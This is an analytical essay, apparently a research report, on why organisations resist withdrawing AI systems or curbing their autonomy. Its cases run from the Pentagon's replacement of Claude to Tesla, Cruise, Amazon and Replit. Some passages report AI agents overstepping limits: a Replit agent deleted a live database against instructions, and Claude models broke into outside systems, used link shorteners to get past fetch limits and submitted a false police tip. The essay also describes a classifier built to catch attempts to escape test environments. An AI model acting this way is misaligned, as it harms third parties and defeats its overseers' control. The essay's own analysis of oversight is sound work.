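Early forecasts varied widely. Michael was confident of a smooth transition (MeriTalk's *DOD CTO predicts minimal disruption in Anthropic exit*). But the military was using Claude in the war with Iran, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

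The six months following Hegseth's designation ended on 3 September. A week later, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The last systems therefore moved at least one week late, and perhaps more than five.

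The most surprising case is Maven, which Reuters' sources had used as an example of how hard the change would be. The change was finished well before the deadline. Saunders had been talking about certifying a new system, but Palantir kept its platform and changed the model inside it, which may have needed less approval. A source close to Palantir had told Scientific American in March that swapping the models was simple. Some of the people who warned of a long and painful transition were contractors who would have to do the work, so they had good reason not to promise a quick job.

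However, almost everything known about the result comes from people with a reason to call it a success. Michael had led the negotiations and oversaw the change. Sankar's company sells the platform, and he credited its commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He may well be right, since AI models improved a great deal in those months, but he gave no figures, and it isn't fair to compare a newer ChatGPT with a version of Claude that users had stopped using months earlier.

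One official told Vincent that, at home with a personal subscription to Claude, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. A better model behind the same restrictions would not have closed much of the gap, so the twelvefold difference does not measure the loss from giving up Claude.

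The length of the phase-out is also weak evidence of how fast the Pentagon could have acted in an emergency. The Pentagon chose six months because it considered continued use tolerable, even in a war. Amodei had also said that he did not want troops to lose important tools during major combat operations, and had discussed a smooth transition with the Pentagon. An organisation that found that a model was sabotaging its work would presumably accept much more disruption to get rid of it within days. Its ability to function afterwards would depend on whether a replacement was ready.

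### What the military did not give up

The Pentagon gave up one company's AI but kept the benefits of using AI, because it had replacements almost at once. OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks within hours of the first order against Anthropic, and by October the military was using models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

Sankar's example suggests how much larger the other loss would have been. He said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. Even if he exaggerated tenfold, a commander who had planned a war around the faster method could not go back to the slower one without serious consequences.

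In the coding-agent example, suppose AI saves the team 5 hours a week and everyone now regards that as normal. If λ is 2, losing it completely would weigh as much as a loss of 10 hours. If the team can move to a rival that saves 4.5 hours, it loses half an hour, which weighs as much as one hour. The team also bears the one-off burden of moving, but its lasting loss is a tenth of the size. The Pentagon's success in replacing Claude is therefore weak evidence that it could do without AI, or put people back into every decision that AI had sped up.

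The change was easier for some contractors because they already had several suppliers. Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons and aircraft, expected minimal impact because it did not depend on any single language model for any part of its work. Michael later said the Pentagon's own reliance on one model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

The case bears most directly on the last step in the argument, from users' displeasure to the organisation's decision. Users' displeasure changed the pace in some offices but did not change the decision. Hegseth and Michael did not have to query data by hand in Excel, and their staff could not take their business elsewhere. The two officials also had a strong motive, since they regarded Anthropic's limits as an intrusion into the chain of command. A company's safety team is usually in a weaker position, because it has to persuade managers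 whose budgets benefit from the AI and may be arguing about a danger that nobody has experienced yet.

### Firms that brought people back

Some organisations have reversed decisions about AI without being ordered to. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice system was handling some of the calls. In August it apologised and told the workers they could keep their jobs. The Finance Sector Union said calls had in fact been rising, and the bank had been offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

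In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant.

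These firms had a financial reason to resist hiring people again, since it meant giving up planned savings. Klarna gave up some of those savings after more than a year with the assistant, which counts against the idea that firms are too reluctant to go back.

These cases count only a little, though, because in both the AI had disappointed the firm, and firms ordinarily give up bad purchases. If the union was right about the calls, the bank never had the saving it expected, so it had no saving to lose. Klarna found that its saving came with worse service. The worry about AI autonomy is about systems that do their job very well but turn out to be dangerous in some other way. For such a system, the time saved, g in the formula for the coding agent, is large, and so is the extra resistance that loss aversion adds.

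Klarna also kept the AI and added people beside it. That is easier than a withdrawal, since nobody who liked the assistant had to stop using it. It may still be a realistic model for safety measures, which often add human work to a process that AI has taken over.

### New features that companies quickly pulled

Technology companies have sometimes withdrawn new AI products soon after launch. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in March 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. In November 2022 Meta removed the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, after three days, because critics had shown that it produced convincing falsehoods. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, about three weeks after launching it, because it produced historically absurd images. OpenAI also reversed its flattering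 update to GPT-4o within four days.

According to the attachment argument, such withdrawals should be easy. At the 20% monthly adaptation rate assumed for the coding agent, the reference point rises by only about 0.11 hours in three days. A team with λ = 2 would then need a safety benefit of 5.11 hours a week to justify withdrawal, compared with 9.66 after a year. Users of Tay and Galactica had no time to build routines around them, and the systems' makers had no revenue from them to protect.

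But the same products were also easy to drop for other reasons. Their faults were public and embarrassing within hours, so keeping them online damaged the companies' reputations. Few people needed them. If a chatbot had behaved well for a year and then posted racist messages, the company would probably have pulled it too. Short holding times and glaring faults nearly always occur together, because a glaring fault is usually the reason a product is withdrawn so early.

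The cases count somewhat against a strong version of the instant endowment effect that Kahneman and colleagues found with mugs. If people became fully attached to an AI feature within minutes, companies should have met loud resistance even when they withdrew it after three days. But they may have met little resistance because the features were not worth much. A better test would compare how long companies took to withdraw useful features that developed equally serious faults at different times after release.

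How long people have used an AI system does not by itself determine whether an organisation goes through with removing it. People had used both GPT-4o and the Pentagon's Claude for more than a year, yet OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users within a week, while the Pentagon went ahead with removing Claude. Who had the power to decide, and what they could use instead, seems to have mattered more than the difference in how long each system had been used.

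### Why these cases may mislead

A bank that apologises for replacing people with AI makes a better story than one that quietly keeps its voice system, so the organisations in the news are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 firms replace staff with AI and 50 of them later bring people back. If journalists write about 20 of those 50 and only five of the other 950, 80% of the firms in the news will have brought people back, compared with 5% of all the firms that replaced staff.

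The selection can also work in the other direction. Firms often change software suppliers without trouble, and journalists rarely write about the staff who didn't mind. Reuters sought reactions to an unusual and controversial order, and angry people had more reason to talk. By September its reporters were hearing mostly from officials at a defence industry conference. The change in tone between March and September may therefore reflect who was speaking as well as how the staff felt.

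The Pentagon may hold better evidence than the press does. It ordered its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products and to certify when they had stopped using them. Those records would cover firms that found the change easy as well as firms that struggled. A researcher who knew when each firm started and stopped using Claude could test whether long-standing users took longer to give it up than recent users with a similar amount of work to move.

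## What happened when an AI's freedom to act was cut back?

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other models, and its staff went on using AI in much the same way. A better test of the argument is a case where people keep an AI system but someone limits what it may do unsupervised. This has happened with cars, coding agents and AI companies' own experiments, but no published study appears to have followed the affected users. The evidence on their reactions comes mostly from regulators' files, news reports and videos that users posted.

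### Tesla's attention checks

Tesla's Autosteer keeps a car in its lane while cruise control manages the speed. The driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. If the driver doesn't, the car is in practice driving itself, so anything that makes drivers pay attention reduces the system's actual autonomy.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. According to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, Tesla said Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Some owners had been using Autosteer since 2015. According to Teslarati, the fix added checks when drivers switched Autosteer on, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

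Tesla sent the fix to cars as a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) as remedied, but installing the update did not necessarily mean accepting the restriction. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports NHTSA's concern that the remedy relied on owners opting in and that drivers could easily reverse it.

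NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. We can't tell from that number whether the checks helped, because nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without them. NHTSA's own test is more informative, because with the cabin camera covered, the agency could find no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began.

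Some drivers had wanted fewer checks even before the recall. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, describes a suggestion on Twitter that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) should no longer get reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. FSD is Tesla's more capable system, but it also requires a driver to supervise it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed with the suggestion and said an update was coming, and NHTSA looked into the proposed change.

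By August 2026, Tesla owners were posting videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television while FSD drove (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*). A US congressman then asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after videos showed 43 drivers asleep (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The videos show that people can get around the monitoring, but not how many do, and people who film themselves breaking the law are unlikely to be typical.

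They don't show loss aversion either. An attention check takes a second or two from a driver who is already watching the road. But someone who answers email during a half-hour commute each way loses five hours a week, as much as the team in the coding-agent example. So the check takes the most from the drivers it is meant to stop. Even if they were never entitled to those five hours, they value them, and a new owner might want them just as much.

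Tesla's records could help distinguish attachment to the old rules from a simple wish for free time. People who bought their cars before the recall lost some freedom that later buyers never had. If the earlier buyers set off more warnings at the same mileage, that would suggest attachment. However, they may have been keener on automation all along. Comparing people who bought just before and just after the recall would reduce that problem, but the first group would have had little time to get used to the old rules.

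Regulators have since moved in different directions. In August 2026 Tesla recalled 2.74 million cars built in China to add in-cabin driver monitoring (Hilotin, in *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*). Popa reports that Europe had by then approved FSD on the basis of a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. Attention checks have stayed in place and spread since 2023, but it is still doubtful how well they keep drivers attentive.

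### Cruise's driverless permits

In August 2023 a California regulator allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

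California took away the cars' autonomy but still let Cruise test them with a safety driver on board. Within days the company stopped driverless operations across the country. It later resumed supervised driving in a few other cities but never reopened its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

This withdrawal held completely, but it provides little evidence about attachment. Passengers had had the round-the-clock service for only ten weeks, they could not keep riding once the cars were barred from carrying them, and many could use Waymo, a rival whose permits the state left in place. General Motors had the most to lose, having spent billions of dollars on Cruise, and it still could not keep the cars on the road.

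In November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when school buses were loading, because its cars had repeatedly passed stopped buses illegally. Waymo updated its software but kept driving at those times.

### Human sign-off for AI-written code

Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours in March 2026. Days later, a briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off for any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026). The note came from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for e-commerce services (Fortune, 2026). Amazon had released its coding agent Kiro the previous July, so its engineers had probably had it for less than a year, though they had used simpler AI tools for longer.

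Amazon played down AI's part in the outages. It told the Financial Times that the review was "part of normal business". Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* notes that internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, whereas Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools. It blamed that incident on an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not on faulty AI-written code. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that Amazon had also called two outages at its cloud business in December 2025 "extremely limited".

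If Amazon was right, the new rule addressed a minor cause of the outages. Amazon's reply also gave engineers a reason to object, because the company was adding checks on AI-assisted work while denying that AI-written code was to blame. The reports quote outsiders such as Musk, who advised Amazon to "proceed with caution", but don't mention any objections from engineers.

The rule restricted people as well as AI. A junior engineer who used to check the AI's work could no longer approve it alone, and might have resented that even without caring much about the AI. Senior engineers got more work. If one of them reviews changes for eight colleagues, each of whom produces five AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take ten hours a day. The senior engineer would have to slow everyone down or approve some changes after a glance, as many users of coding agents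 already do. This problem would exist even if nobody was attached to AI. PC Gamer points out that Amazon wanted more oversight from fewer people.

Nobody outside Amazon seems to know whether the sign-off rule lasted. The Legal Insurrection blog post *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* describes the new controls as a 90-day reset. If the rule was part of that reset and Amazon did not renew it, it ended in about June. Engineers who expected the rule to end would have had less reason to fight it. Amazon kept its AI coding tools throughout.

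Replit, a smaller company, restricted its coding agent with its users' approval. In July 2025 the agent deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change code. The customer had wanted such protection, and separating the databases removed the agent's most dangerous power without making users approve every step. Because users lost so little, the case is weak evidence of how people would react to losing a permission they valued.

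Users have complained more about limits on how much an agent can work. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude usage, after a few subscribers had been running Claude Code around the clock. Many subscribers objected, but the company kept the limits. Those who lost usage were getting less for the same price, so their anger isn't evidence of bias. The limits also left the agent free to act without approval while it was running.

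### Anthropic cuts off its own tests

AI companies sometimes restrict systems that only their own staff use. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards, and that in one case an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. Anthropic paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their earlier work.

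Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new safeguard the company built, a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

A safeguard of that kind could easily miss a model that misuses internet access it has been given. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several such cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that should have required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic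 briefed the White House.

InternetUA's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів* (2026) reports that one of the forms was a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. According to the article, Anthropic found the new problems in a review it had begun in July, and was switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents.

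Anthropic imposed this broad restriction after incidents that it considered much less severe than the earlier ones, with minimal effects on the outside world, so the danger of each action can't fully explain the decision. The review had shown that models were misusing ordinary web access without the company noticing at the time, which is a good reason to cut off more than the tests known to have gone wrong. Embarrassment over the government websites may have mattered too.

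No public account describes how Anthropic's researchers reacted. Their evaluations presumably lost some realism, since an agent that works from saved copies of web pages can't show everything it would do on the live web. But Anthropic suspended access only in internal evaluations, so no customer could cancel a subscription over it. Cutting off the internet for customers' agents would have been a much harder test of its willingness to withdraw autonomy.

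Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also describes the suspension as lasting until Anthropic can guarantee control. The company set a condition instead of an end date, so the restriction won't expire on a set date. But Anthropic decides when it has met the condition, and it wants the access back. If its researchers resist, they may argue for a loose definition of "control" without openly opposing the suspension.

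### Does an accident make withdrawal easier?

| Restriction | What prompted it | How quickly it followed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's attention checks | Many crashes | 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation | Tesla, after talks with NHTSA |
| Cruise's permits | A pedestrian's injury | 22 days after the accident | California's Department of Motor Vehicles |
| Replit's database separation | A deleted database | A few days after the deletion | Replit |
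| Amazon's sign-off rule | Several outages | Days after the longest outage | A senior vice president |
| Anthropic's internet suspension | Unintended actions on websites | 71 days after its first report of related incidents | Anthropic |

Cruise and Replit each faced quick action after a single striking accident. Tesla's restriction took far longer, even though people had died. NHTSA eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part. Unlike a robotaxi, a Tesla has a driver who is supposed to be watching, so investigators had to work out whether the driver or the system had failed. As Amazon's reply shows, people can also accept that an accident happened but deny that AI caused it.

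Accidents can change a decision for good reasons. In the coding-agent example, a failure that would cost 10,000 hours had a 0.07% chance of happening in any week. Suppose the firm arrived at that figure because it was unsure how reliable the agent was. It gave a 90% chance that the weekly risk was only 0.01%, and a 10% chance that it was 0.61%:

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.61% = 0.07%

If the agent then causes such a failure the following week, the more dangerous possibility becomes far more likely. By Bayes' rule, its probability rises from 10% to

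(0.1 × 0.61) ÷ 0.07 = 87%

The estimated risk for each later week rises to about 0.53%, and the expected loss rises from 7 hours a week to 53. That is far above the 9.66 hours at which even the loss-averse team would withdraw the permission after a year. An accident can thus overcome attachment just by raising people's estimate of the risk. If the firm had already been certain that the risk was 0.07%, the accident should not have changed its estimate.

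An accident may also make people feel a danger as a loss, even if they had already estimated the risk correctly. In the coding-agent example, loss aversion then slightly favours withdrawal, so a frightened team could give up a permission that was worth keeping. We can't tell from any of the five cases how much of the response came from new information and how much from alarm, because both pushed in the same direction.

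The cases also can't show how much harder it is to withdraw autonomy when there has been no accident, because a company that quietly narrows an agent's permissions after an internal warning may never make the news. A fair comparison would need records of every restriction safety staff proposed, including those managers rejected.

For the gravest risks, waiting for an accident would defeat the purpose of being able to withdraw AI autonomy. Anthropic's October decision is therefore somewhat encouraging, because incidents that did little harm were enough to bring a broad restriction. Such near misses might prompt other companies to act in time, if they look for them and treat them as evidence of danger. But a manager could also read a near miss as proof that the safeguards are good enough.

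### Regulators, managers and quiet resistance

Safety regulators sometimes meet at least as much resistance as product managers do. California's regulator stopped Cruise's driverless service outright, but NHTSA held talks with Tesla before the recall. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), these began on 16 October 2023, eight weeks before Tesla filed the recall. Tesla disputed the agency's analysis and designed the fix itself. Both regulators were concerned with safety, but Cruise needed a permit to run its service, whereas Tesla's cars already belonged to private owners.

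Product managers are in a weak position when users can take their money elsewhere, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o. They have more power over employees, who rarely resign over an approval rule. Regulators tend to step in when a danger is serious, so if the public accepted their restrictions more readily, the danger could be a better explanation than trust in regulators. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell two groups of users about the same restriction for the same risk, but tell one group that it came from a regulator and the other that it came from the product's maker.

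Open protest can also be a poor measure of resistance, because people can get around some restrictions without openly opposing them. Other restrictions work whatever users think of them. Cruise's cars could not carry passengers without a permit, and Claude can't misuse a live website that it can't reach. But attention checks and sign-off rules work only if people pay attention. After the recall, a Tesla driver could obey the prompts and still look away, or cover the camera, and Amazon's senior engineers could sign off changes they had not read. A company that restored human approval could check for this by adding a few known errors to the changes awaiting approval and counting how many its reviewers caught.

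## Is it loss aversion, or is the loss simply real?

People may resist losing an AI system because it is useful, and they might mind just as much if someone stopped them from getting it in the first place. On this view, they once went without it easily only because the AI was worse then, or because they didn't know how much it would help. People can also get around a restriction without being loss-averse. An engineer who approves changes without reading them may be short of time, and a driver who covers the cabin camera may want to answer email.

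The coding-agent example shows why this objection is hard to answer. With λ = 2, a team that has had the permission for a year wants a safety benefit of 9.66 hours a week before giving it up. The agent's time saving accounts for 5 of those hours and loss aversion for the other 4.66. But an unbiased team would demand the same benefit if its real loss from going back had grown over the year from 5 hours a week to 9.66. An observer who saw only the refusals could not tell the two teams apart.

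### Lost output

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 gives one measure of the real loss, though today's agents do far more of the work. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months. During the ban, the Italians' output of code and new projects fell by 6.4% relative to the others, and they took up fewer new programming languages. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no significant overall loss from the same ban, but it covered only the first few days, and some of the loss may take weeks to appear.

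The 6.4% is an average over all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a third of them used it, those users lost about 19% on average. The two studies' results for beginners also conflict. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that they did worse.

People can also overestimate a tool's benefit, as the developers in METR's first study did, without being loss-averse. Someone who makes that mistake would both pay too much to get the tool and ask too much to give it up.

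### Switching costs

A team that has built scripts around an agent that never asks for approval has to rewrite them if approval returns. If the rewrite takes 100 hours, it adds an average of 2 hours of work per week to a 50-week withdrawal, but 10 hours per week to a ten-week pause. One-time work like this therefore discourages short precautionary pauses the most, although a firm that is unsure about a danger may want to start with one.

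The Pentagon's delay in removing Claude may be an example. Citing a BBC report, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, but Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reports that nobody has explained it.

Switching costs usually grow with time, because people keep building on what they have. They also depend on the supplier. Wu describes research which found that customers' switching costs varied widely among online brokers.

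### Decline of unaided skill

People who let AI do a task may get worse at doing it themselves. This makes going back harder and also reduces the safety benefit of doing so, because a reviewer who is out of practice catches fewer errors.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57% of the last three problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74%. Part of that gap may have come from how Liu and colleagues excluded weaker participants. In a second experiment that corrected this flaw, the gap was smaller, with scores of 71% and 77%. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, though participants had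 chosen how to use it.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, but the participants had missed some practice and may also have been less willing to try. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. That would shift their reference point, so a test taken just after the AI is removed can reflect both lost skill and the reaction that loss aversion describes.

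How people use AI seems to matter a good deal for how well they later do without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that later unaided performance depended more on how much reasoning people had kept doing themselves than on how often they had asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that made people think about when to rely on AI, and those who received it later did about as well unaided as people who had never had AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised study in which access to AI made programmers learn an unfamiliar code library less well.

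The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, where software can point out possible growths to the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections that the patients differed between the two periods and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

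A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. But the margin of error would allow a true fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software had also not improved these doctors' results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that trainees taught with AI did better in later examinations, though the study included only six doctors.

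It is therefore still uncertain how much skill experienced people lose. A firm may have a bigger problem with staff who joined after it gave the AI autonomy, because they never learned to do the work themselves.

### Reactance and attachment to a persona

Reactance depends on how a withdrawal happens. A developer may refuse an order to restore approval because it takes the decision away from her, then restore approval herself the following week. Lai found that posts with the most coercive wording about GPT-4o's removal were also the most likely to protest in terms of rights. Reactance could be as strong when a permission is withdrawn on its second day as when it is withdrawn after a year.

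Attachment to a persona takes longer to form. Wu reviews a 12-week study in which 25 users of the companion app Replika generally developed relationships with the chatbot gradually. Lai describes research by Jaime Banks on the closure of another companion app, Soulmate. Users who thought they could move their companion tried to recreate it on another service, while those who saw it as tied to the app mourned it. An equally capable substitute may therefore not help someone who has lost a particular companion. Calling this grief a bias would be as odd as calling grief for a pet a bias.

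Attachment is hard to separate from usefulness in practice. In Wu's study, 63% of the posts that cited GPT-4o's personal help or a shared history of work also cited trust or a continuing relationship.

### Competition

A firm may want to withdraw a permission but fear that its rivals won't. Suppose the firm would give up 7 hours a week to avoid the danger, and the permission saves 5. If customers would leave for a faster rival, a loss equal to another 4 hours, the firm would lose 9 hours by withdrawing alone, so it keeps the permission. If the rival withdrew too, the loss would be only 5 hours, and both would withdraw. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) compares such situations to a party where some guests will dance once one person does and others wait for a group, so nobody dances if nobody is willing to go first.

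Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this kind of pressure among college students. TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave the app for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but $40 if the other participating students at their university left too. They would have paid $28 on average for the whole group, themselves included, to be off it. The students mostly feared missing out, whereas firms fear losing customers, but the same questions would work for managers. If a firm wanted less money to withdraw together with its rivals than to withdraw alone, the difference would show how much of its reluctance comes from competition.

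Competition makes AI autonomy more valuable to every firm and puts the same pressure on those that never granted it. It gives firms that already have autonomy no more reason to keep it than other firms have to adopt it.

### Two explanations from politics

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that a group can reject a change that would benefit most of its members, even if every member is rational and indifferent to risk. Their example concerns trade policy, but the same structure fits a firm of 100 people voting on whether to restore approval. Suppose the change would save 60 of them the two hours a week they each now spend repairing the agent's mistakes, but would take two more hours a week from each of the other 40. The firm would save 40 hours a week overall.

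Forty of the winners work in security and support and know that they would gain. The other 20 are among the 60 developers, none of whom can tell beforehand whether she would be one of them. Each developer therefore expects

(20 × 2 − 40 × 2) ÷ 60 = −0.67 hours a week

and all 60 vote against. If management restored approval anyway, 60 of the 100 employees would find themselves better off and would vote to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where business opposed the change, authoritarian governments imposed it, and business then became its firmest defender.

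Uncertainty can also lead a group to adopt a change that most of its members later regret. They can reverse the change once they see how it has affected them, but a group that rejects a good change doesn't find out what it would have gained. Over time, this favours the status quo.

The model fits a recent permission less well, because developers still remember what working with approval prompts was like. After several years, many developers won't have tried it, and the uncertainty will have grown. Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, adds that people move into the activities that a change rewards and then vote to keep it. An engineer who has taken a job managing a dozen unsupervised agents has good reason to oppose approval prompts, even if she would have voted against the agents at the start.

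The political scientist Pierson (1996), in *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, asked why governments find it so hard to cut benefits. Cuts impose clear losses on a concentrated group in return for uncertain gains spread over everyone else. People with a lot at stake have good reason to organise, and they often belong to networks that keep them informed. Large programmes also create such networks. One such network, the American Association of Retired Persons, had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300 by the late 1980s.

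Suppose restoring approval adds five hours of work a week for each of 50 developers and saves 10,000 customers three minutes a week each. The customers gain 500 hours in total and the developers lose 250. But a developer has good reason to spend an hour writing an objection, while hardly any customer will write in support to save three minutes. Managers would hear almost entirely from the developers, even though the customers have more at stake overall.

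Pierson also thinks that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so his explanation includes something like loss aversion. In *Welfare State Reform Over the Very Long Run*, he reports that benefits stayed strikingly stable over roughly three decades of pressure for cuts. Either part of his explanation could account for that stability.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how resistance to withdrawal should change under each explanation if one condition changes and the others stay the same.

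| Explanation | Users have had the AI longer | They get more notice | The substitute is better | They may choose whether to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Rises, then levels off | Falls if notice comes early enough to change expectations | Falls | Little change in the price they ask |
| Lost output | No change unless the AI becomes more useful | Little change | Falls | Little change |
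| Switching cost | Rises as they build more around it | Falls, because they can prepare | Falls if it works with their existing tools | Falls if they can pick a convenient time |
| Decline of skill | Rises | Falls if they use the time to practise | Falls if it does the same work | Little change |
| Reactance | Little change | Falls somewhat | Little change | Falls sharply |
| Attachment to a persona | Rises | Little change | Little change unless the persona carries over | Little change |
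| Competition | Little change unless rivals adopt it too | Little change | Falls | Little change unless rivals also withdraw |
| Uncertainty about who gains | Rises as fewer people remember the old way | Falls if they can try the change first | Falls if they have tried it | Falls, because those who lose can opt out |
| Concentrated losers | Rises as users organise | May rise, because they have time to organise | Falls | Falls, because they have less to fight |

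Most of the explanations predict that resistance will rise with time, so greater resistance among long-standing users than new ones would be weak evidence of loss aversion. The cases in the earlier sections are relevant to some of the other explanations.

| Case | What happened | What it excludes as the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users protested although they still had GPT-5 | Decline of skill, since nobody had to work unaided |
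| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Users protested more, despite 15 days' notice | Decline of skill, and uncertainty, since users had had six months to try the newer models |
| The Pentagon's Claude | Some staff delayed, then moved to other models | Attachment to a persona, since the complaints were about work |
| METR's developers | Volunteers held back tasks they might have to do by hand | Reactance and concentrated losers, since each developer chose freely and alone |
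| Tesla's attention checks | Some drivers evaded the checks | Attachment to a persona, since they kept the same system |
| Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank | Both brought people back after the AI disappointed | None, since they had less to lose than they had expected |
| Tay, Galactica and Gemini's pictures | Companies withdrew them within weeks | None, since short use and obvious faults came together |
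| Cruise's permits | A regulator took the cars off the road | None, since passengers could not resist |
| Amazon, Replit and Anthropic | Each restricted an AI system, with no reported resistance from its users | None, since users' silence has many possible causes |

Every case is compatible with both lost output and loss aversion, so more cases of the same kind are unlikely to settle the question.

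### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could recruit 800 developers who use the same coding agent with approval switched on. They would randomly assign a quarter of the developers never to get permission to run it unattended, and the others to have permission for a week, three months or a year. They would stagger the starting dates so that all the periods ended on the same day and everyone valued the same version of the agent.

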